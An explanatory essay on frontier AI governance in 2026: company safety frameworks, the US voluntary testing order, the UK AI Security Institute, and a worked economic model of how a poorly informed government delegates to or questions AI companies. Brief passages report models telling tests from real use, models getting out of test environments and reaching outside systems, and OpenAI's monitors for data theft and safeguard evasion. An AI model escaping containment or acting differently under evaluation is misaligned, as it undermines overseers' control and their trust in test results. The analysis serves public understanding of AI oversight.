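# When private companies lead AI and governments understand little of it: which forms of governance are likely, and why

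## Who builds advanced AI, who oversees it, and what governments do not know

"Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did a single job. A few private companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the leading models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024. Kim contrasts this with the early internet, where the US Defense Department set the research agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols, and private firms worked within a framework the state had designed. In Kim's account, AI firms laid the foundations themselves,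 with their own capital. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work to check it.

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, counts voluntary standards, industry norms and the practices of individual companies as governance, alongside binding law. In that sense, frontier AI already has a good deal of governance, much of it private. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that a small number of firms make many of the most consequential choices (what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it), but grants that states keep strong powers over markets, chips and the firms themselves. It is still an open question what kind of governance tends to follow when companies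 lead and most governments cannot judge what those companies are building.

### How a company makes and releases a model

Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gains broad but unrefined abilities. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Engineers add filters, tools and an interface, and the company deploys the resulting system and monitors it. During much of this process, developers test how useful the model is and whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

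At each of these steps the company normally decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into tiers. A model in the lowest tier for cyberattacks may offer help that people could find in public sources. A model can reach the highest tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Staff test the model against the tiers, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and may clear it for internal use or release if that risk falls within levels the company considers acceptable. OpenAI drew up the tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the results, though it may bring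 in outside experts.

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is already doing real work, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version and with permission to change code or launch new training runs. A company may therefore decide first to deploy a model internally and later to release it, and outsiders normally see only the release.

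Governments usually play a small part in overseeing advanced AI. Under a 2026 US executive order, companies could voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release (Semafor, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The European Union, California and New York have binding laws, but these rely heavily on companies to assess, document and report their own risks.

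### Four things a government can lack

People who say that governments "don't understand AI" may mean any of four things, and a government can have one without the others.

A government may lack facts about the models. In August 2026 Anthropic itself described an unreleased system, "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding and data generation and which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An internal system generates none of the user complaints, press coverage or independent research that a public product attracts whether or not its maker wants them. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. California and New York require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their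 assessments of the risks from internal use. But the summaries don't include the underlying test data, and neither law sets up an independent way to verify them.

Officials who have the facts may lack the expertise to interpret them. During talks in June 2026 over Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's co-founder Tom Brown took government specialists line by line through how the models behave under stress, according to a source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The government had expertise of its own in these talks, but the person explaining the evidence worked for the company whose models were in dispute.

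Britain is the clearest case of a government with technical capacity but little legal authority. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has world-class technical capacity but depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute report summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange in which a peer said that the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both beforehand, but the claim about what it found is the peer's, and the exchange leaves open whether Anthropic fixed anything before the launch. Even if the institute finds a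 problem, it has no statutory power to delay a launch.

Governments also need staff to carry out their decisions. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. To do the same for AI, a government would need enough engineers to follow systems that companies can retrain and reconnect continuously. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not police companies, lists more than 100 technical staff on its website. Who directs the staff also matters. The US Commerce Department's testing centre is nominally independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

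The four lacks can also make one another worse. For example, a lack of information can keep regulators from using their legal authority. Under a federal bill that Kwon and Casper examine, regulators could demand code, training data and the model itself from any covered developer. But they would first have to know which companies had a model that brought them under the law, and a model used only inside a company gives no outward sign that it exists.

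### Hidden information and hidden action

Information asymmetry, where a company knows things about its models that the government does not, comes in two forms. Economists describe them in terms of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the standard names: adverse selection, when the principal has incomplete or misleading information about the agent's capabilities or character before delegating, and moral hazard, when the agent has private information or works unobserved and can therefore drift from the principal's goals. Governments did not hire AI companies, so the comparison is loose, but the distinction still applies well. A government may not know what a model can do (hidden information) or how carefully the company tested it (hidden action).

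When a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, outsiders can't tell whether the model is unable to hack or the testers gave it only an afternoon and poor tools. OpenAI's framework treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, which implies that a low score is weak evidence of safety. A government that ran its own test could learn a good deal about the model but almost nothing about the company's diligence. To judge that, it would need internal records, inspectors, or employees willing to talk. California protects some employees who report such concerns, but New York's law has no equivalent provision.

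Companies also have an incomplete understanding of their models. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes test results less trustworthy for everyone, including the developer. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the top danger level in its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

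Complete disclosure would therefore bring officials up to the company's level of knowledge but leave both uncertain about the model. An outside tester may even know more than the company on a particular point, as the UK institute did if the peer's account is right. The gap between company and government still matters, because the company knows what it tested, what it skipped and what it is running internally.

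### Six possible outcomes

Six broad outcomes seem possible.

- Self-regulation: companies write, apply and check their own safety rules.
- Industry-shaped regulation: binding rules exist, but their content follows the preferences of the companies they bind.
- Abrupt intervention: a government does little for a long time and then acts suddenly, with broad and ill-fitting powers.
- State direction: government decides what companies build or deploy, whether or not it owns them.
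- Third-party oversight: private auditors or licensed bodies check the companies, and government supervises the checkers.
- Informed public regulation: a public agency can judge the models itself and has the power to act on its judgement.

Three questions help to tell them apart.

| Outcome | Who writes the rule? | Who checks compliance? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company | The company | The company |
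| Industry-shaped regulation | Government, largely on the companies' terms | Government, relying mostly on company reports | Usually the company; government only in narrow cases |
| Abrupt intervention | At first the company, then government in a hurry | Almost nobody outside the company until government steps in | Government, with little warning |
| State direction | Government | Government | Government, which also steers what gets built |
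| Third-party oversight | Government, or a private body with its approval | Private auditors or licensed bodies | The auditor by refusing approval, or government on the auditor's findings |
| Informed public regulation | A public agency, under powers from the legislature | The same agency, with its own tests | The agency |

In practice, industry-shaped regulation and informed public regulation can look identical in a statute book, since government formally writes the rule in both. Telling them apart requires knowing where the content came from and whether the agency could have noticed a problem with it. Rules that companies like are not necessarily bad. Regulatory capture is the narrower case in which industry influence turns rules or regulators away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The third question is also incomplete. A system like Model 2 has no release to stop,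 so one must also ask who could halt its internal use.

Different forms of governance can coexist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's own account of its procedures, but it also serves as the safety framework required under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. In its policy proposals, OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules, California bills on independent assessment and AI auditors, and voluntary industry-led standards. Some critics of the present arrangement also favor more than one form. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "a technically capable government agency" is needed, which is close to informed public regulation, and that third-party audits with legal liability are also necessary.

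These arrangements can also follow one another quickly. In June 2026, days after news of the voluntary US testing arrangement, Anthropic withdrew access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a Commerce Department directive. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI planned a limited rollout but told the government that this was not the approach it preferred for the long term. Such a request does not fit neatly into any of the six rows, because officials had no formal veto under the voluntary arrangement but still changed what the company did.

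### Four wider scenarios

These outcomes mostly concern a government and the companies within its reach. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, work on a larger scale and sort the possible geopolitical responses to advanced AI into four scenarios:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work, and at some point use them for a worldwide moratorium.
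- US National Project: the US government becomes heavily involved in development and races to establish unilateral control over AI worldwide.
- Light-Touch: private companies carry on developing AI, and government intervenes little.
- Threat of Sabotage: great powers keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with each other's projects.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development, and they favour the halt. Readers can use their scenarios without sharing that view. They expect the actual outcome to combine elements of the scenarios.

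Light-Touch is the natural starting point because they identify it with the world as it stood in May 2025. Under it, government might help with security but would otherwise leave "the CEOs or boards in control". They do not expect it to last. Self-regulation fits within Light-Touch, as do the milder forms of industry-shaped regulation and third-party oversight. State direction overlaps with the US National Project, although a government can direct companies without racing anyone. Informed public regulation does not clearly fit any of their scenarios, since an agency with the skill and the power to block a model is more than a light touch and much less than a national project. The Light-Touch label already fits the United States less well after the events of June 2026, by which time officials had shown that they could get a model withdrawn. Companies still made the day-to-day decisions about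 what to train, how to test it and how to use it internally.

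## How a poorly informed government decides: a worked model

A government that knows less than the company it oversees can write a rule based on the little it knows, question the company before writing the rule, or leave the decision to the company. These choices correspond roughly to abrupt intervention, industry-shaped regulation and self-regulation. A model from economics, simple enough to work through by hand, shows why equally ignorant governments may choose differently.

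### The set-up

Let t be the right strictness for a rule, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (the tightest restriction anyone would consider). The government does not know t and treats every value as equally likely, while the company knows t exactly. If the final rule has strictness y, the government's loss is (y − t)². Doubling the error therefore quadruples the loss, and a rule that is too strict is as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount.

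The company wants a rule of t − b, where b is its bias, or how much laxer a rule it wants than a government that knew the facts would want. If t is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the company wants a rule of 0.5. Both sides know b, and both agree that a more dangerous model needs a stricter rule, so they disagree only about how strict the rule should be.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the general version of this game, in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver who then decides. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the paper uses the same equal-chance, squared-loss version as here, except that its adviser wants more of something, such as military spending, while the AI company wants less. Reversing the direction of the bias does not change the losses.

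### Setting a rule blind, or letting the company decide

If the government has no information about a model, its best rule is 0.5, the middle of the scale, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. This rule fits some models, but it is 0.4 too strict for a harmless model with t at 0.1 and 0.4 too lax for a dangerous one with t at 0.9.

If the company decides, it sets the rule at t − b. For the government, that rule is always too lax by b, so its loss is b². (For very low values of t this puts the rule slightly below zero, which the model allows for simplicity. Forbidding negative values would make delegation slightly better for the government.) At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.010, about an eighth of the loss from the blind rule, because the company's rule, though biased, still tracks t, which the blind rule can't do.

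Delegation stops being worthwhile when b² exceeds 1/12, or when b exceeds about 0.29. That threshold is the standard deviation of t, which measures how far off the government's blind guess typically is. So the government should leave the matter to the company as long as the company's bias is smaller than the government's typical error. Two equally ignorant governments can therefore end up with very different rules because one puts b at 0.28 and the other at 0.30. For a model with t at 0.3, the more trusting government ends up with a rule of 0.02, which is practically no restriction, and the other imposes 0.5.

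In practice a government would have to guess b, and doubt about the company's motives weakens the case for delegation even if the average guess stays the same. Suppose the government thinks b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The average is 0.25, which is below the threshold, but the average of b² is 0.085, so the blind rule is narrowly better. Because large biases do disproportionately more harm, a scandal that makes officials less sure of the company's motives can push them towards the blind rule even if they learn nothing about the technology.

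### Asking the company first

Asking the company improves on guessing less than one might expect. Suppose b is 0.1 and the government believes whatever figure the company reports. When t is 0.7, the company will report 0.6, because it wants a rule of 0.6. The government could correct for this by adding 0.1 to every report, but then the company would report 0.5. Each correction gives the company a reason to distort its report more, so the government cannot trust any exact figure.

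The government can believe a vaguer statement. If the company says only whether t is below or above 0.7, the government sets the rule at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A company whose t is 0.8 would like a rule of 0.7. It tells the truth, because a rule of 0.85 is 0.15 stricter than it wants, while lying would get it a rule of 0.35, which is 0.35 laxer than it wants.

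The dividing line has to be at 0.7 because a company with t = 0.7 is indifferent between the two messages. Its preferred rule is 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both 0.35 and 0.85. If the government put the line at 0.5, a company with t slightly above 0.5 would claim to be below it, so that message would no longer be reliable. For any bias b small enough for two messages to work, the line is at 0.5 + 2b.

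The government's average loss is now (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or 0.031, which is well below the blind rule's 0.083 but about three times the 0.010 from delegation. Most of the loss comes from the reassuring message, which covers 70 percent of the scale. The message "above 0.7" is an admission against the company's interest and covers only 30 percent, so an official in this position learns more from a company's warning about its own model than from its reassurance.

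These results agree with those of Crawford and Sobel, who prove that in every equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) the adviser in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof in a corrigendum, and the theorem stands. Crawford and Sobel also show, under some further assumptions, that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. In the model here, a company with b at 0.05 can credibly use three messages, divided at about 0.53 and 0.87. With b at 0.2 it has two, "below 0.9" and "above 0.9", and with b at 0.25 or higher nothing it could say would be believable.

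Real people seem to be somewhat more honest than the model predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* describes laboratory experiments in which less information got through as the players' interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predict. But senders consistently revealed more than the theory allows. It is doubtful that this extra honesty carries over to companies with lawyers and a lot of money at stake.

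The conversation can also fail completely. If the government expects empty statements, it ignores them, and the company then has no reason to say anything informative. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists however small the bias is. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that neither side can escape it alone, whereas delegation avoids this risk because it has only one equilibrium. A country whose officials and technology companies have long distrusted each other could get the blind rule's 0.083 even where 0.031 was possible.

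### Why a government might ask anyway

With these numbers, delegation always beats asking when the company can say something credible. With two messages, the loss from asking is b² + 1/48, which is about 0.021 more than the loss from delegation whatever the bias. Once b passes 0.25, asking is no better than a blind rule, but delegation is better than both until b reaches 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that a principal prefers handing over control to asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe the trade-off as losing information if the decision-maker keeps authority or losing control if it gives authority away.

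But delegation requires the government to promise not to override the company, and that promise may be hard to keep. If the company sets the rule at 0.5 and everybody knows that b is 0.1, the government can work out that t is 0.6 and will want to raise the rule to 0.6. A company that expects this will no longer choose t − b, and the government is back to asking for advice that the company shades. *Optimally Biased Expertise* makes this point for the same uniform, squared-loss setting, where any misalignment makes the principal willing to override the agent. Dessein likewise finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

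Governments can seldom commit this firmly, since a later legislature can repeal whatever an earlier one promised. So a government that would do best by delegating may still ask, because it can't credibly promise not to intervene. Officials were asking in this sense during the June 2026 talks over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when Anthropic's co-founder explained the test evidence to government specialists.

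The gap between asking and delegating may also matter less when a government decides whether to allow a release. Strictness in the model varies continuously, but a release decision is closer to a yes or a no. *Accept or Reject* finds that, for yes-or-no decisions, asking and delegating lead to the same outcome when the principal has no information of its own. As the agent's bias grows, the principal approves more bad projects. If this applies to AI, an uninformed government with the formal power to block releases would allow the same ones as a government that left the choice to the company.

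### What testing changes

Suppose the government now has some technical capacity and can run a test that shows only whether t lies in the lower or upper half of the scale. It sets the rule at 0.25 or 0.75 accordingly, and its loss falls from 0.083 to 0.021 (1/48). Its typical error halves, so the threshold for delegation also halves, from about 0.29 to about 0.14. The loss under delegation doesn't change, because the company already knew t.

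The table gives the government's average loss for three levels of bias. Smaller is better.

| Company's bias (b) | Government testing | Government sets its own rule | Government asks, then decides | Company decides | Best for the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | Company decides |
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.010 | Company decides |
| 0.2 | No | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | Company decides |
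| 0.2 | Yes | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.040 | Own rule |
| 0.35 | No | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.123 | Own rule |
| 0.35 | Yes | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.123 | Own rule |

Testing changes the decision only at b = 0.2, where the government goes from leaving the company alone to writing its own rule. At b = 0.35 it would have written a rule anyway, and testing cuts the loss from that rule to a quarter. At b = 0.1 the test doesn't help, because the government still does best by delegating. A government that trusts its companies therefore has no reason to run a coarse test, and may be poorly prepared if that trust proves mistaken. Only a finer test would help. If testing could narrow t down to a quarter of the scale, the loss from the government's own rule would be 0.005, and it would write the rule itself even at b = 0.1.

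Testing can also reduce how much the company can credibly tell the government. At b = 0.2, an untested company can credibly say whether t is above 0.9, but once the government knows which half t is in, the company has nothing credible to add. The government is still better off with testing, because its loss falls from 0.061 to 0.021. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that when a decision-maker has an imperfect private signal about the truth, the expert's reports can become less informative. A government should therefore expect some of what it learns from testing to replace what companies used to tell it.

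### What the model leaves out

Real governments have more options than a fixed rule or complete delegation. A government could set a minimum and let the company choose anything at or above it, which requires no knowledge of t. With b and the minimum both at 0.35, the government's loss is 0.065, compared with 0.083 under the blind rule and 0.123 under full delegation. A well-chosen minimum beats the blind rule for any bias below 0.5, so the sudden flip at 0.29 occurs only when a government, for legal or political reasons, considers just the two extremes. A minimum differs from the veto that Dessein warns about because the company knows in advance what the government will accept.

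The government could also delegate to someone other than the company, and Dessein identifies cases in which handing control to an intermediary is optimal. If the company has b at 0.3, slightly too biased for delegation, and an auditor has a bias of 0.15, the company is more candid with the auditor than it would be with the government, because the auditor's interests are closer to its own. The auditor asks the company whether t is above 0.8 and sets the rule itself. The government's loss is 0.066, compared with 0.083 for a blind rule and 0.090 for full delegation to the company. An auditor somewhat sympathetic to the industry can therefore be more useful than a neutral one, as long as the government doesn't overrule the auditor.

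The model has only one company, but several build frontier AI. Whether a government gains from consulting more than one depends largely on whether their biases point in the same direction. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second fully informed adviser who speaks after hearing the first. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. With two companies that both want laxer rules and have biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the government can do no better than the 0.031 it gets from asking the first alone. If the advisers are biased in opposite directions, consulting both helps unless both are extreme, in which case neither reveals anything. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that when the biases are opposed, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can lead the advisers to reveal everything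 they know.

For AI, this suggests that hearing from a fourth or fifth laboratory is less valuable than hearing from a competent critic who wants stricter rules than the government does. But that critic would need to know as much as the laboratories, and few outsiders do. Rival companies often don't know the details of each other's models either, so the result fits general questions, such as how dangerous automated hacking is, better than questions about one system. The result also depends on the government keeping the decision. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, which models delegation, finds that a second expert can be useful even with the same bias or a larger one, and that the principal prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

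Companies also don't fully understand their own models, so they can't know t exactly, which weakens the case for delegation. Suppose the company knows only which half of the scale t is in. The government's loss from delegating then reflects the company's error as well as its bias, and equals b² + 1/48. The bias below which delegation is better drops from 0.29 to 0.25. If the government can run the same coarse test, it should never delegate, because delegation's only advantage in the model is that the company knows more.

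The model also assumes that the company can say anything without penalty and that nobody can check it. Much of what AI companies tell governments is close to this, such as the confidential quarterly risk summaries that come without test data. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts models of this kind with an older line of work on verifiable disclosure, in which a company can withhold information but can't lie. Companies also have a reason to want verification. At b = 0.1, a company that can only talk has an average loss of 0.041, measured against the rule it would like. If it could prove t, the government would set the rule at exactly t, and the company's loss would be 0.010. Being unable to prove t therefore adds 0.031 to the company's average loss, and the same amount to the government's.

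Politics would enter the model mainly through the loss. A minister who expects to be blamed for a disaster but not for a product that never appeared will treat laxity as the worse error. If the loss from a rule that is too lax is four times the loss from one that is equally too strict, the best blind rule rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the threshold for delegation falls from 0.29 to 0.19. Fear of disaster therefore makes an ignorant government quicker to step in and stricter when it does, and much of the burden falls on harmless models. Money would enter through the government's target. Theories of capture that go back to the economist George Stigler centre on the exchange of favours between industry and officials, which in the model would move that target towards the company's. The measured conflict b would then shrink, and delegation would look more attractive although nothing had changed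 for the public.

### When the government can learn only from the company

The political scientist Nolan McCarty takes up a harder case in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), which starts from the debate over financial reform after the crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks and restrict their products, while opponents of intervention wanted little more than an end to taxpayer bailouts. The Dodd-Frank law in the United States reflected a compromise that left the basic structure of finance alone and gave regulators more capacity and stronger powers to watch it. That compromise works only if regulators can acquire the capacity. McCarty worries that in a complex field they come to rely on the industry's expertise, and that their decisions then favor the industry.

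*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) presents a formal model of a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature decides whether to give the agency power to regulate. The firm knows most about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The main result is that as policy becomes more complex, regulatory outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers.

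The simple model gives partly the same result. If complexity means more uncertainty about t, the threshold for delegation rises, more governments leave the decision to the company, and rules become laxer by b. But if a government keeps the decision and only asks the company, its rules are less accurate but no laxer on average. At b = 0.1 it sets a rule of 0.35 seven times in ten and 0.85 three times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average of t. In McCarty's model, the outcome can favour the firm even when an agency has the formal power to regulate, which is closer to what people usually mean by industry-shaped regulation.

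McCarty also assumes that the firm must invest to acquire knowledge. When the agency's preferences diverge from the firm's, the firm invests less in self-regulation for fear that the agency will use the results against it. In the simple model, the company knows t for free, however strict the government is. An AI company has to pay for its safety tests, and may run fewer of them if it expects each finding to lead to a new restriction. A strict regulator that depends on the company for information could therefore reduce what anyone knows about AI models, an effect the table does not include.

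McCarty's prediction is strongest where officials have no source of expertise apart from the firm, which is only partly true of AI. Britain has an AI Security Institute, so it is closer to the table rows that include testing. But companies take part voluntarily, and a company that dislikes how the government uses the results can withhold its next model from testing.

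## The case that companies will mostly regulate themselves

A company that can withhold its next model from government testers already has most of the control, and the simplest prediction is that it will keep that control. Self-regulation will continue unless governments act to change it. The worked model gives this prediction some support, because delegating to the company works better than a rule set without the company's information, unless the company's bias is large.

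### The argument for leaving companies alone

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that good economic decisions depend on knowledge of particular circumstances, which is scattered among many people and which no central authority can collect. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this to technology law and concludes that regulators have to guess where a technology is going and write that guess into law. With chatbots, for example, a hospital learns which mistakes in a summary of patient notes are dangerous, a law firm learns which ones its staff catch anyway, and the developer hears from both through complaints and lost sales. An official writing one rule about chatbot errors for everybody would need to know all of this, and much of it would have changed by the time the rule took effect.

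Rules are also hard to update. According to Dickinson, US agencies must go through so many procedural steps to change a rule that they increasingly issue informal guidance instead, leaving the old text in force. Rules about AI can become outdated quickly, even when companies write them. Axios reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. A company can replace such a document whenever its leaders agree to, whereas a legislature may need years to change a law.

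Under self-regulation, careless companies could still face punishment. Dickinson relies on general law, such as the law of negligence, contract and fraud, which courts can apply to a new technology without a new statute. A judge looks at a harm that has already happened, so nobody has to forecast it. Customers can leave a company whose product leaks their data, and engineers who think their employer is reckless can move to a competitor. If these pressures are strong enough, a company's bias will be small, and delegation will be sensible as well as easy.

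Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge applies much better to the uses of AI than to the most capable models. Thousands of businesses each know how they use a chatbot, but a small number of people at one company have the evidence on whether an unreleased model can break into a well-defended network. An agency could get that evidence by demanding test results or running its own tests. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed rules on use, but a much weaker reason to avoid inspecting frontier models.

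Liability also has gaps. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compared lawsuits with safety rules and found that lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand the risks better than officials do. Lawsuits work badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $3 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the spending is worthwhile for society. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it saves money by taking the risk.

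Victims may not know that anything happened. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of a test environment, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business daily 北京商报. Two outside companies whose systems the models had reached noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic behaved much as a defender of self-regulation would hope, but without its disclosure, courts and customers would not have known there was anything to punish.

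### How a company safety framework works

A typical company framework combines a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard that becomes compulsory at the threshold, and a decision by the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

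The Critical rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level for cyberattacks. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one of these safeguards. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within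 a further 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses a substantial amount of computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work itself uses, and no law obliged OpenAI to design the system this way.

But each of the four parts depends on the company's judgement. OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to apply the stricter controls, but a less careful company could have concluded from the same test results that the model was still below the threshold. Phrases like "sufficiently minimize" have no numerical definition. The company can also rewrite the framework, as OpenAI is now doing. OpenAI says it needs an approach that goes beyond the current document, so the new rules may well be stricter, but outsiders have no say in them.

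### Whether companies keep their commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). Sixteen companies eventually signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

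A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company that does not guard them at all. The study therefore measures whether the public can tell that a company has kept its word, which matters a good deal if reputation is supposed to keep companies in line in place of a regulator. Developers are also disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored them out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, and found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

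A company can also keep a promise that was weak to begin with. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. They scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52 percent. Most of the companies did not state in their frameworks how much risk they would accept or what level of capability would make them stop development.

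For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute had a panel of outside experts grade companies' safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and several other companies got a D. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, but its ranking broadly agrees with the scores for the White House commitments, where OpenAI also came out near the top. The gap between the leaders and the rest is a problem for self-regulation, because promises by the most careful companies don't restrain the others.

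### The American arrangement in 2026

The June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing left the details to a separate framework, which officials said was complete at the start of August. They went through it with more than ten companies at the White House on August 4. The framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The government would review each model for up to 30 days in a high-security environment with restricted access and detailed logs. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions, so the review would come after most of the training and internal use.

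The White House decided not to publish the framework (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies the tests of hacking ability and the threshold at which a model falls under the scheme, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios, in effect, that the government need not broadcast something merely because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, even though the two sides had reached an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

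A secret standard weakens outside pressure, one of the main supports of self-regulation, because customers, journalists and investors can't punish a company for falling short of a standard they have never seen. There may still be good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test.

It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it soft compliance and says a company cannot really refuse once the White House regards its model as a security risk. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports her view alongside the June episodes, when officials got Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI to limit a release. On this reading, American companies govern themselves until the government objects, possibly with little warning.

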